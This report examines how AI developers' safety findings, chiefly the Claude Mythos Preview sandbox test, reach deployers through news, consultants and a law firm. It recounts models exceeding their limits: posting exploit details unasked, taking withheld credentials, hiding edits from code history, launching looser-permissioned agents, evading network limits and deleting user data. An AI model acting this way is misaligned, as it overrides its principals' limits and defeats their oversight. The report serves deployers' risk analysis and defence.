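# How AI developers' safety findings reach the companies that deploy and buy their models

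## What do AI developers publish about safety, and who passes it on?

A few companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Far more companies use someone else's model in their products or daily work. This report calls them deployers, or buyers when discussing how they choose and pay for models. Increasingly, deployers run agents, which are models that can run commands and edit files on a computer, whereas a chatbot only answers. An agent with access to company systems can break them, so the deployer has to choose its controls: what the agent can access, which actions need a person's approval, and who monitors the logs.

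Developers hold much of the evidence for those choices. They test their models at length and publish a good part of what they find in system cards, risk reports and incident reports. These documents are long and technical, and most people who set controls probably learn of the findings second-hand, from journalists, consultants, law firms, industry bodies and companies that sell security products.

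### System cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposing that every released model come with a "short (one to two page)" record of its version and maker, its intended and excluded uses, its performance across different groups of people and conditions, and any caveats. Their two sample cards covered a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments. They listed organisations deciding whether to adopt a model among the cards' readers.

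A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, reporting its tests, observed behaviour and safeguards. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), from the software company Red Hat, repeats a common comparison of a model to an engine, which goes nowhere without a chassis and wheels. It credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises along the whole chain from data to model to product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers now use "model card" and "system card" for much the same documents.

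The cards have since grown much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included, for the first time, a detailed alignment assessment, meaning tests of whether a model acts against what its makers and users intend. The contents list in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind a widely reported sandbox test, goes up to page 245. Two months later, the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reached 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The reviewer who wrote the post regularly read these cards but admitted to skipping parts.

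Anthropic's staff wrote the Mythos Preview card, drawing partly on tests by outside groups and government organisations. It covers biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, hacking skill, alignment, the model's possible welfare, benchmark scores and staff impressions. The card serves several audiences, and Anthropic wrote part of it because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risk, calls for it. A company about to let an agent read its email would care most about prompt injection, which is text planted in a message or web page that the agent mistakes for an instruction. Anthropic put those results in an appendix starting on page 232, though it was not putting this model on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published that September, opens with an executive summary that covers the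 results area by area, which saves readers time.

Other developers publish less, or use different formats. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers on their commitments to share test results. Anthropic scored 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft 64% each, and Google DeepMind 43%, and the lowest score was zero. These scores measure only commitments, and a developer can publish more than it has promised. Google does issue model cards, and Microsoft publishes similar documents called "Transparency Notes". Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect the lack of a common format to confuse anyone comparing products. Publishing more also has a drawback for developers, since it gives the press more to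 write about.

### Risk reports and incident reports

A system card reports results, while a risk report argues how much risk a model poses, given its behaviour and the safeguards around it. In October 2025, Anthropic released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which it presented as practice for possible later obligations. Two reviews accompanied it, one internal and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The report put the risk that a model's own actions would contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible".

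Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, shows how such an argument works. A model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds. Anthropic used alignment tests to estimate the likelihood of an attempt and its monitoring and security to estimate the likelihood of success, then combined the two estimates into an overall rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the same kind of reasoning as numbered claims, for example that "expected harm from known misalignment is low".

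Outside reviewers are among the intended readers of developers' safety reports, but the developer sets the terms of the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using only the internal version of the August report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

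A deployer can easily misread the rating at the end of a risk report. The April report is mostly about Anthropic's own heavy use of the model inside Anthropic. It leaves out dangers from outside use, because few outsiders had access. The August report does cover outside use, but under a claim that catastrophic harm is unlikely there compared with internal use. So a rating of "low" is no estimate of the chance that an agent wipes a customer's database. Damage of that humbler kind turns up elsewhere. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, collects complaints from software developers about another company's model, and notes that OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand. (Software wrote the entry's summary, so it deserves some caution.)

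Developers publish incident reports after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company then searched its records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems. The report covers what happened, how each model reasoned, what had failed in the set-up and what Anthropic would change. Affected organisations need such reports first, followed by other developers and security teams.

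OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is a summary for general readers, accompanied by a full technical report and a separate investigation by METR and the research group Redwood Research. Nobody has settled what such reports must contain. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools as the information that would help explain an incident. OpenAI conceded, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that neither it nor the wider field had "a clear standard for how to report misalignment". Some of what developers disclose never becomes public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes system cards from the private periodic reports that newer laws require.

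### The terms, and a locksmith

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a program or agent can reach. A sandbox escape occurs when the program or agent gets out by defeating a working barrier. If it gets out because someone left the sandbox unsecured, the fault is a misconfiguration.

A restriction bypass occurs when an agent gets around any limit on its actions, such as a missing permission or a blocked command. A locksmith who is refused the key to the stockroom and borrows a colleague's has bypassed a restriction, but he hasn't broken out of anywhere. Every sandbox escape is a restriction bypass, but a headline writer who calls every bypass an escape will misreport some of them.

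A model's capability is what it can do when someone asks it to try, and its propensity is what it tends to do unasked. Similarly, a locksmith may be able to open most front doors in the street, but his employer worries about whether he tries the neighbours' doors at night.

Under these distinctions, the first of the two July disclosures describes an escape, because OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to get out of a sealed environment. In the second, Anthropic's models went out through a connection that someone had left open. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) makes the same distinction in its report on the company's recent internal tests. Where Anthropic had used its own sandbox tools, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, but no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to outside systems.

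### Why developers test with the safeguards off

Commercial models have safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate programs that check inputs and outputs and block forbidden uses such as writing malware. If the classifiers stay on during a test of hacking skill, the result largely measures the classifiers. The developer would learn little about what an attacker could do after getting past them, or how strong they need to be. Anthropic gives this reason for testing without them, saying it aims "to measure what the underlying model can do".

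However, "safeguards off" can mean different things. Developers sometimes test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks even the training that teaches a model to refuse. The models in Anthropic's July incidents had that training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that customers get. The Mythos Preview card reports results from the final model with safeguards except where noted, and it notes several exceptions, so two numbers from the same card may describe different setups.

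The difference between the model tested and the product sold is easiest to see in Anthropic's current range, which includes one model sold under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 is available to everyone, and its safeguards redirect queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, in under 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 is the same model with some of those safeguards lifted, for a small group of security organisations. A finding about Mythos 5's hacking therefore does not automatically apply to a company that has bought Fable 5. Anthropic judges that its standard safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in the July incidents.

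Such tests still matter to ordinary buyers. A classifier that looks for malware probably would not stop an agent that deletes the wrong folder while doing legitimate work, and a tendency to push past obstacles may show up both in the tests and in ordinary use. Vetted customers who get Mythos 5 also run a model much closer to the one tested.

### From the developer to the boardroom

Developers are the first to summarize their own safety findings. They publish a new model's card alongside a launch post, which is meant to win customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the price near the top and has one section on safety and alignment, among others on performance, science and availability. The earlier post for Fable 5, in June, summarized the alignment assessment in a few lines and referred readers to the card.

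Journalists come next, and they need something new that people will read to the end. In September 2026, OpenAI released its first six reports under a new disclosure scheme. The news site Axios covered them under a neutral headline, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), while Fortune's headline was *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). A security chief who saw only the Fortune headline would be more alarmed than one who saw only the Axios headline. Specialist commentators read far more closely, but they also select what to cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, explains that after so many system cards he concentrates on what is new. That suits his regular readers, but a first-time buyer may need to know about an old weakness that nobody has fixed.

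Coverage of the August risk report shows how the later steps work. The report is 186 pages long and, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, covers three catastrophic threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The trade site SiliconANGLE covered it in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Three days later SC Media, a security trade title, condensed that story into a one-minute brief, *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The brief correctly reports the main news, that Anthropic had raised one rating from "very low" to "low". But it lists two threats instead of three, and it puts models tampering with an organisation's systems under "smaller hazards", although Anthropic's rating concerns catastrophic harm. It also dates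 the July incident report to June and places the incidents in "internal tests", though they happened in an outside partner's test environment.

Consultancies, law firms, industry bodies and vendors then turn the finding into advice. For example, Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic's Risk Report*, a news item on the vendor's site, has a box headed "The play" that advises readers to review permissions, process isolation, monitoring and shutdown controls before they deploy several autonomous agents. Consultancies look for the client's next project, law firms for duties and liability, industry bodies for guidance that all their members can accept, and vendors for a problem that their product addresses. These interests need not make the advice dishonest, and some of these organizations read the developer's document directly without waiting for press coverage. The advice finally reaches a security chief,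 who wants to know which settings to change, and a board, which wants to know whether to worry and whether someone is dealing with the problem.

A summary is good enough if a deployer relying on it would choose the same controls as one who had read the original. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, since any summary of 186 pages leaves nearly everything out. By this test, SC Media's wrong month is harmless. The phrase "smaller hazards" is worse, because it could lead a board to put off limiting what its agents can reach. The phrase "internal tests" may also matter. The open connection in July came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, and a deployer who knew that might check its own contractors' network settings.

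Whether a summary passes the test depends on how the firm will use the model. A firm whose staff only chat with a model that has no access to company systems could rely on almost any of these summaries without harm. A firm about to give an agent unrestricted access to its production servers needs to know which version the developer tested and with which safeguards. The test also doesn't assess the original document. If a system card lacks a fact the deployer needs, a faithful summary of it will pass and the deployer will still choose badly.

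## What did the press make of the Claude Mythos sandbox test?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Section 4.1.1 of the model's system card lists cases in which the model acted recklessly, by which Anthropic means ignoring obvious or explicit safety limits. The first case is a sandbox test, which reporters were retelling within a day.

### The test

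Anthropic gave an earlier version of the model a sandbox computer that should have been able to reach only a few predetermined online services. A simulated user told the model to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model used weaknesses in the system to gain broad internet access, through what Anthropic calls a "moderately sophisticated multi-step exploit". It emailed the researcher, who was eating a sandwich in a park. Without being asked, it also posted details of the exploit on several public but hard-to-find websites.

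The card's label for the episode is "Leaking information as part of a requested sandbox escape". The label distinguishes the requested escape, which shows what the model can do, from the leak, which nobody asked for and which is evidence of what the model tends to do.

A footnote limits the finding by noting that the sandbox computer was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to Anthropic, the model did not show that it could access those weights, which it would need in order to run independently of the company, or any of Anthropic's internal systems.

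A reporter who leaves out that the sandbox test involved an early version of the model overstates the danger somewhat. All the severe incidents in section 4.1.1 involved versions that predated some of Anthropic's most effective changes to the training. Readers still have reason to worry, though, because Anthropic's staff were already using the version in the sandbox test, and the company had shared earlier versions with some outside pilot users. Anthropic considers the final model greatly improved and had not seen it misbehave as severely, but it still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

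### What a deployer could have used

Other passages in the card, such as section 3.4, are more relevant to a deployer's controls than the escape is. That section covers tests by outside partners on an early snapshot of the model, which was very good at getting out of sandboxes through known vulnerabilities and misconfigurations. In a harder test, Anthropic reports, the model found no new way to break a sandbox that the testers had set up correctly and patched. A security team can therefore reduce the risk by patching its sandbox and checking the settings.

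The result is limited because the testers capped how much text the model could process, and Anthropic expected the model to do better with a higher cap. The result also covers only one model. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that a testing partner had seen the newer model exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment, an incident the company rated low severity. The result does not contradict the sandwich story either, since section 4.1.1 does not specify how well Anthropic had patched or configured the barrier that the model defeated.

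In Section 4.1.1, Anthropic also urged outside users to keep the model away from any work in which recklessness could do damage that is hard to undo. Wiping a database without a backup would be an example. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a feature called auto mode that checks the agent's commands before they run and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic said auto mode appeared to reduce the risk substantially, but added that "we do not expect it to be sufficient to fully eliminate risk". A deployer who follows this advice would keep the model away from irreversible actions even with auto mode on.

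In April only the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software, could use the model, so a journalist writing for the general public could reasonably leave the advice out. But the advice had some bearing on everyone else's agents, because Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on general sale, was more prone to unwanted actions than even the early versions of Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 was less capable, so its unwanted actions tended to do less damage.

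### Nine articles compared

Nine articles from April 2026 give an idea of how much of this reached the public. Three come from large or long-established news organisations: Axios (*The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing*), Ireland's national broadcaster RTÉ (*Fail Safe*), and Scientific American (*What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*). Four come from technology sites: The Next Web (*Anthropic's most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher*), Gizmodo (*Anthropic's New Model Is So Scarily Powerful It Won't Be Released*), Tech Newsday (*Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing*), and Futurism (Landymore, *Anthropic Warns That "Reckless" Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing*). The other two come from the specialist newsletter Understanding AI (*Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous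 to release*) and the cryptocurrency site Yellow (*Claude Mythos Escaped Sandbox, Hid Evidence*).

A dash in the table marks an article that leaves out the sandbox test altogether.

| Article | Escape requested? | Early version? | What the model did not reach? | Patched sandbox held? | Advice to users? | Posting unasked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | No | No | No | No | No | No (posting only) |
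| RTÉ | – | – | – | No | No | – |
| Scientific American | – | – | – | No | No | – |
| The Next Web | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gizmodo | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tech Newsday | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Landymore | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Understanding AI | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Claude Mythos Escaped Sandbox, Hid Evidence* | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

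Seven of the nine articles describe the test. Of these, four mention that the model was asked to escape, three mention that it was an early version of the model, and none mentions what the model did not reach. Six report that the model posted without being asked. None of the nine mentions that a patched sandbox held, and one passes on the advice to users. The nine articles are an illustrative sample rather than a random one, so the counts cannot show how common these gaps were in all the coverage.

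Coverage was weakest on the facts that would help someone set controls, even in the good articles. Landymore describes the test accurately, including the simulated user's instruction, the message to the researcher, the earlier version and the uninvited posts. He then compares it with an older experiment in which a version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive, and notes that Mythos, "unlike" ChatGPT, succeeded. He specifies that Mythos succeeded in reaching the internet, but the comparison could leave a hurried reader thinking that it had copied itself. Mentioning the footnote about the weights would have prevented that.

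Understanding AI has the fullest account and is the only one of the nine to quote the advice. However, it quotes Anthropic's view that auto mode "appears to substantially reduce the risk" and omits the rest of the sentence, where Anthropic says it does not expect the feature to remove the risk. The article does leave open whether such tools can keep up with better models, but a deployer might still read it and decide that switching on auto mode was enough.

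Other writers also got the essentials right. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026), a 21-minute summary of the documents, explains that a simulated user had instructed an early version to try to escape. Business Insider also mentioned "instructions that encouraged it to break out of a virtual sandbox", as quoted by a commenter in return2ozma's forum thread, *Anthropic says its latest AI model is too powerful for public release*.

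The two articles that leave out the test are little worse for it. RTÉ explained for a general audience that the model could find and exploit software flaws if a user directed it to. Scientific American reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model against very weak defences, a limitation that none of the other eight articles mentioned. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. The limitation is useful for a deployer to know, though it concerns attacks on other people's networks, not agents in a sandbox.

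Even a close reading of the card could leave out the patched sandbox, which held. Mowshowitz's long commentary on the card, *Claude Mythos*, concentrated on alignment and left the whole cyber section, where that sandbox appears, for later posts.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

The full headline in The Next Web says that the model escaped and emailed a researcher, "so the company won't release it", which gets the reason wrong. In section 3.1 of the card, Anthropic says it restricted access because of the model's improved hacking skills. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and Anthropic wanted defenders to use it first. The company considered the reckless behaviour separately and concluded that the model's usefulness, above all for defence, justified risks that seemed manageable.

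The body of The Next Web's article describes the hacking skills and presents them as what Anthropic found too significant to release. But it calls the escape "the more consequential detail" and says the model escaped in an uncontrolled environment, when it did so in a test that Anthropic had set up for that purpose. The article also presents a quotation from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his view of what the incident implies, but the quotation is about making the internet more secure in an age of AI hacking and doesn't mention an escape.

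Other outlets also linked the incidents to the limited release, with varying confidence. The headline of *Claude Mythos Escaped Sandbox, Hid Evidence* continues "Now Anthropic Won't Release It". Tech Newsday wrote that, according to Anthropic, reckless behaviour was "a key reason" for the limited release, but further down gave misuse as the reason. Understanding AI named both the incidents and the model's hacking skill, and Landymore wrote that the incidents gave "a partial idea" of Anthropic's reasons. Five of the seven articles that describe the test link it to the decision in some way. The milder versions are defensible because Anthropic attributes the decision "largely" to the hacking skills in the card's introduction, which leaves room for other reasons.

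Plenty of coverage correctly reported why Anthropic held the model back. Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026) pointed to thousands of software vulnerabilities that had no fix. Business Insider, in an article that a blog excerpted as *Anthropic Said It Couldn't Release A Potentially Powerful Update To Claude Opus* (2026), reported that Anthropic was worried about how good the model was at finding serious vulnerabilities. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* opens with Nicholas Carlini, whom Anthropic pays to look for ways hackers could abuse its models, trying out Mythos while at a wedding in Bali in February.

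The mistake could lead deployers to misread Anthropic's next step, which was to put Claude Fable 5 on general sale in June with added safeguards. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview in April mainly because of the risk from hackers, so the June release shows mainly that it was ready to rely on its safeguards against misuse. A deployer who believed that Mythos Preview was withheld for escaping could instead take the release as a sign that Anthropic's models no longer escape. The release gives deployers little reason to relax the limits on an agent doing legitimate work. In the June card, Anthropic noted that general availability had created "new pathways from which harm could arise".

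### Who told the model to escape?

Tech Newsday began its article by reporting that the model had escaped its sandbox and "accessed the internet without authorisation". The next paragraph explained that the model had been told to try to escape. A careful reader can reconcile the two statements, but many people read only the first paragraph. The opening also appears separately from the rest of the article in the AI Incident Database, a public register, which reproduces it among its collected reports.

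Anthropic's wording may have contributed to the confusion. In the card, Anthropic writes that the model succeeded in escaping and "then went on to take additional, more concerning actions". It next describes the exploit that gave the model internet access, so a quick reader could think the model wasn't meant to get that access. But the model had been told to escape and send someone a message, which it could hardly have done without some outside connection. Whether it needed such broad access is a fair question, but "without authorisation" is still a poor description of a test in which the simulated user had told the model to break out.

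A security chief understands "unauthorised access" to mean an intrusion. One who took the phrase at face value would conclude that the model breaks out on its own initiative, and might ban agents from the company even though a patched and properly configured sandbox would have dealt with much of the risk.

A smaller error in the same article could mislead readers in the opposite direction. Tech Newsday reported that the model kept its unauthorised edits out of "system logs", but Anthropic says it kept them out of the change history of some code. A company with well-protected system logs might read the article, feel safe, and never check who can rewrite its code history.

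*Claude Mythos Preview*, a post by Charles389no on the developer forum DEV, leaves out the request completely and states that "The model was not instructed to break containment". The post lists six new categories of threat, beginning with sandbox escape, and shows how to detect them with an open-source security tool. Charles389no tells security teams that a capable model will probe every sandbox, "not because it was told to, but because it can".

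Charles389no reasonably recommends watching an agent for signs that it is probing its surroundings. Section 4.1.1 contains better evidence for this control than the requested escape. In several cases, earlier versions of the model obtained credentials and other resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, while trying to complete some other task. But Charles389no's recommendation rests on a false premise, which could distort a team's priorities. A team that expects its agents to defeat any sandbox unprompted may spend its money on detection and neglect patching, even though patching held up in the outside test.

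The model's instructions included both the escape and the email, but a news item on NetEase, a Chinese web portal, also wrongly said of them, "No one told it to do this." An article on gentic.news (2026), which the site labels as AI-generated and which relies on a social media post, said the model emailed the researcher "autonomously."

Sceptics focused instead on the request. *The Anthropic scam?*, a mocking commentary, points out that the testers had told the model to try to get out and to report back if it succeeded. That is correct, and it makes the headlines about a machine breaking free look exaggerated. But the request explains only the escape and the email, not the posting.

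### The posting that nobody asked for

Going by the table, the press reported the unrequested posting more consistently than any other detail of the test. All seven articles that describe the test mention the posting, and all but Axios make clear that the model did this unasked. Axios at least hints at it by filing the story under "Hack + brag". Even a third-hand account on a Kenyan site, News Trends' *Alarm as Unreleased AI Breaks Free During Safety Test*, included the point, crediting Business Insider with reporting that the model had posted the details "without being asked".

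Four of the seven headlines mention the escape and none mentions the posting, although Gizmodo's subheading mentions leaking information. The Next Web's headline also mentions the email, which the simulated user had requested. A board member who read only the headlines would have learned about the model's capability but not its propensity.

The Next Web and *Claude Mythos Escaped Sandbox, Hid Evidence* both report that the posting was unasked, but they don't mention that the model was asked to escape. Their readers would assume the whole sequence was the model's own idea and see the posting as a minor part of it. Only four of the seven articles report both that the escape was requested and that the posting was not, so their readers can tell what the model was told to do from what it chose to do.

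The escape is a reason for deployers to patch the sandbox and check its settings. An agent that already has internet access for its work could leak something through a similar post without escaping, so the posting is a reason to also control what agents can publish or send outside the company, for instance by requiring a person's approval.

In the card, Anthropic also reports that an earlier version of the model, while preparing code for a staff member, put it on a public web page against that person's intent. Gizmodo and *Claude Mythos Escaped Sandbox, Hid Evidence* both mention the case. It involved no sandbox or simulated user, and is probably closer to what could go wrong in an ordinary company than the sandwich story.

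The policy paper *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites the extra steps the model took to publicise its success, alongside other unauthorised actions that earlier versions took while pursuing tasks set by users.

One posting by one early version cannot show how often a model will go beyond its instructions. The sandbox test was also poorly suited to measuring this, because it began by ordering the model to break a rule. Anthropic now has a more suitable test, described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). In it, Claude models do routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something left outside that would help. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of these cases, though once there they behaved badly far less often than earlier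 models had. Simple measures available to deployers, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut how often the models reached outside by up to 96%.

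## What did consultants, law firms and security vendors tell their customers?

Customers pay consultants and lawyers to tell them what to do, so a mistake in a consultant's briefing can lead to a wrong setting even if few people read the briefing. Eight texts from the spring and early summer of 2026 give an idea of what customers heard about Mythos Preview and the models that followed it. They come from two accounting and consulting firms, a research company, a law firm, a policy institute, an industry body and two security vendors. Only the law firm and the policy institute cite Anthropic's system card. The others relied on Anthropic's announcements, the UK AI Security Institute's tests, press reports or their own data.

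### A weapon in someone else's hands

KPMG Canada's slide deck *Claude Mythos* (April 2026) treats the model as something an attacker might soon have. It advises Canadian companies to patch faster, replace unsupported software and check their suppliers. Only one of its sixteen recommended actions, "Safeguard AI", is about controlling a company's own AI systems, and it is a single sentence listing monitoring, behavioural analytics, automatic policy enforcement and the detection of synthetic content. None of the deck's fifteen questions for companies to ask themselves concerns the AI agents they already run. The deck omits the sandbox test and Anthropic's advice to keep the model away from work where a reckless act would be hard to undo.

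This emphasis was reasonable in April. KPMG's clients could not buy Mythos Preview, and a bank running decades-old software had more to fear from an attacker using such a model than from the model itself. Some of the advice would also help with a company's own agents. KPMG told clients to isolate critical systems so that one break-in would not expose everything, and the same isolation would restrict an agent that exceeded its instructions. On a page about the model's limits, KPMG noted its inconsistent success against "deeply sandboxed systems", which is close to the card's finding that a patched sandbox held. But KPMG was writing about attackers. Clients would have had to work out for themselves that a good sandbox also limits their own agents, and they could have followed nearly all the advice in the deck and still left a coding agent able to delete their servers.

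Forvis Mazars, another accounting and consulting firm, gave its article the same main title, *Claude Mythos*, but was calmer. It relied on the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation and judged the model significant, though less so than much of the coverage suggested. It also acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is good marketing. Its priorities were much like KPMG's, including patching as a metric for the board to track. It added that companies must also be able to detect and contain a break-in, because they can't patch flaws that nobody has found. Companies need the same abilities when the intruder is their own agent, but Forvis Mazars did not make that connection, and it too left out the sandbox test and the advice to users.

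Forvis Mazars overstates one result in its article, writing that the model "could not successfully attack industrial control systems". In the card, Anthropic describes an outside test in which the model failed to get through one simulated industrial network. The cap on text that limited the sandbox result also applied to this test, so the failure should give factory owners little reassurance.

Forvis Mazars also writes that many organisations are making "risk judgements based on media coverage and second-hand analysis". It attributes this to unequal access, because most organisations had no exposure to the model or "its documentation". But Anthropic had published the card on 7 April. Outsiders could not test the model, but they could read the results of Anthropic's own tests in the card. A client who believed the article would have had no reason to look for them.

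### Did a rule keep the model off the market?

Anthropic writes in a footnote to the card that its decision not to release the model publicly "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". But under the heading "No public release", KPMG wrote that Anthropic had classified the model's capabilities as "triggering its Responsible Scaling Policy thresholds", which most readers would take as the reason for the decision.

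KPMG was not entirely wrong about the thresholds. In the card, Anthropic goes through four dangers that its policy covers:

- **Sabotage by a model with wide access to sensitive systems.** Anthropic found that this threshold applied to Mythos Preview, as it did to some of its earlier models.
- **AI that dramatically speeds up research.** Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached this threshold, but was less confident than it had been about any earlier model.
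- **Help with known chemical or biological weapons.** Anthropic found it hard to be sure and applied strong safeguards anyway.
- **Help with new weapons of that kind.** Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of this threshold.

Anthropic limited access mainly because of hacking, which is not one of the four. The sabotage threshold cannot explain the decision either, since Anthropic had put earlier models that met it on general sale.

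The mistake would hardly affect how fast a client patches, but a board that believes a written rule kept Mythos Preview off the market may assume that the same rule will stop the next dangerous model. Anthropic withheld the model because of a judgement about hackers, and two months later it judged its new safeguards good enough to sell Fable 5. Like the risk reports, the policy does not protect against ordinary damage. According to the card, "catastrophic" in the policy refers to harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

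### Where a quotation came from

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published a paper on Mythos from its Labs on 13 April, six days after Anthropic's announcement. The paper's references include press reports but not the system card. Its summary says that nobody had asked the model to email the researcher, but the main text says that somebody had, and the system card confirms this. Readers who saw only the summary would therefore get the wrong idea of what the model does unasked.

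The Alliance also credits Anthropic with a phrase about "adequate goal constraints", citing Landymore's article in Futurism, but the phrase isn't in that article. It probably comes from The Next Web, where a reporter wrote, without quotation marks, that Anthropic saw the escape as the model's "agentic capabilities operating without adequate goal constraints". Eleven days after the Alliance's paper, VectorCertain's press release *An AI Escaped Its Sandbox, Emailed a Researcher* (2026) repeated the reporter's sentence almost word for word and credited The Next Web.

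The phrase does not appear in section 4.1.1 of the card, where Anthropic describes the episode. Anthropic writes there that its models were, at least loosely, trying to finish a user's task "by unwanted means", and that it was fairly confident they had no hidden goal. The reporter's account is close to this. The Next Web, however, concluded that a software bug can be patched but that a model clever enough to get around its isolation is a different kind of problem. A deployer who mistook this for Anthropic's own diagnosis might wait for a better-behaved model and neglect patching, which had held up in the outside test.

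Still, the Alliance was right to advise companies to limit what their agents can reach over a network, and the card contains good evidence for this. Anthropic found through monitoring that both the final model and earlier versions very occasionally shared confidential material with colleagues by putting it on web pages that outsiders could open. Anthropic saw no malicious intent, but added classifiers and controls on a proxy, a gateway that outgoing traffic has to pass through. Network limits are not enough on their own, because during training the model occasionally got around them to download data that would shorten its task. A company would still need to fix gaps in those limits and monitor the traffic.

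A company that followed the Alliance's network advice would therefore have put much the same control in place as one that had read the card. Advice can be sound even when the account of events that comes with it is flawed, especially if the advice is standard good practice. A flawed account does more harm when a company has to decide which of several good practices to pay for first.

### From the card to the contract

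The American law firm Nelson Mullins makes the fullest use of the card in *For Those About to Agentic, We Salute You!* (2026), a note for companies that use or are considering AI agents. The note cites the card by section number in its footnotes. It explains that someone asked the model to escape but nobody asked it to post the details, and that the worst behaviour came from earlier versions. It gives cybersecurity as the reason for the limited release. It also quotes Anthropic's advice to users in full and calls it "a reasonable contractual floor for any agentic AI deployment", which extends the advice to companies that would never get access to Mythos Preview.

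Nelson Mullins then turns the incidents into terms that a customer could ask a supplier to accept.

| What Anthropic reported in the card | What Nelson Mullins suggests for the contract |
|---|---|
| The model posted details of its exploit unasked | A list of actions the agent may take, with anything else counting as a breach |
| Earlier versions obtained credentials that Anthropic had withheld | A warranty that the model will use only listed resources, and compensation for leaks it causes on its own initiative |
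| An earlier version kept unauthorised edits out of the code's change history | Tamper-evident logs kept out of the model's reach, and a right to audit them |
| The model started other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Disclosure of such agents, with the customer's limits applying to them too |
| Anthropic advised against uses where reckless actions could do lasting harm | A person's approval before the agent deletes, publishes, pays or sends anything to third parties |

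The firm also notes that a standard breach-notification clause covers intruders but may not cover a supplier's own model exceeding its instructions. It wants the notice period to start when the supplier learns of the problem, which may be long before the customer notices anything. It advises asking an insurance broker whether a policy would pay for damage done by an authorised AI tool, since no court has yet ruled on the question.

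A breach clause in a contract may get a company its money back, but it won't stop the agent or restore a database that had no backup. Small customers who buy on standard terms may not be able to negotiate such clauses. Customers can apply some of the suggestions directly as settings, especially the approval step and the protected logs. Nelson Mullins gives a reason to test those settings. Researchers found that Claude Code silently ignored customers' own blocking rules in some circumstances, a flaw that has since been patched.

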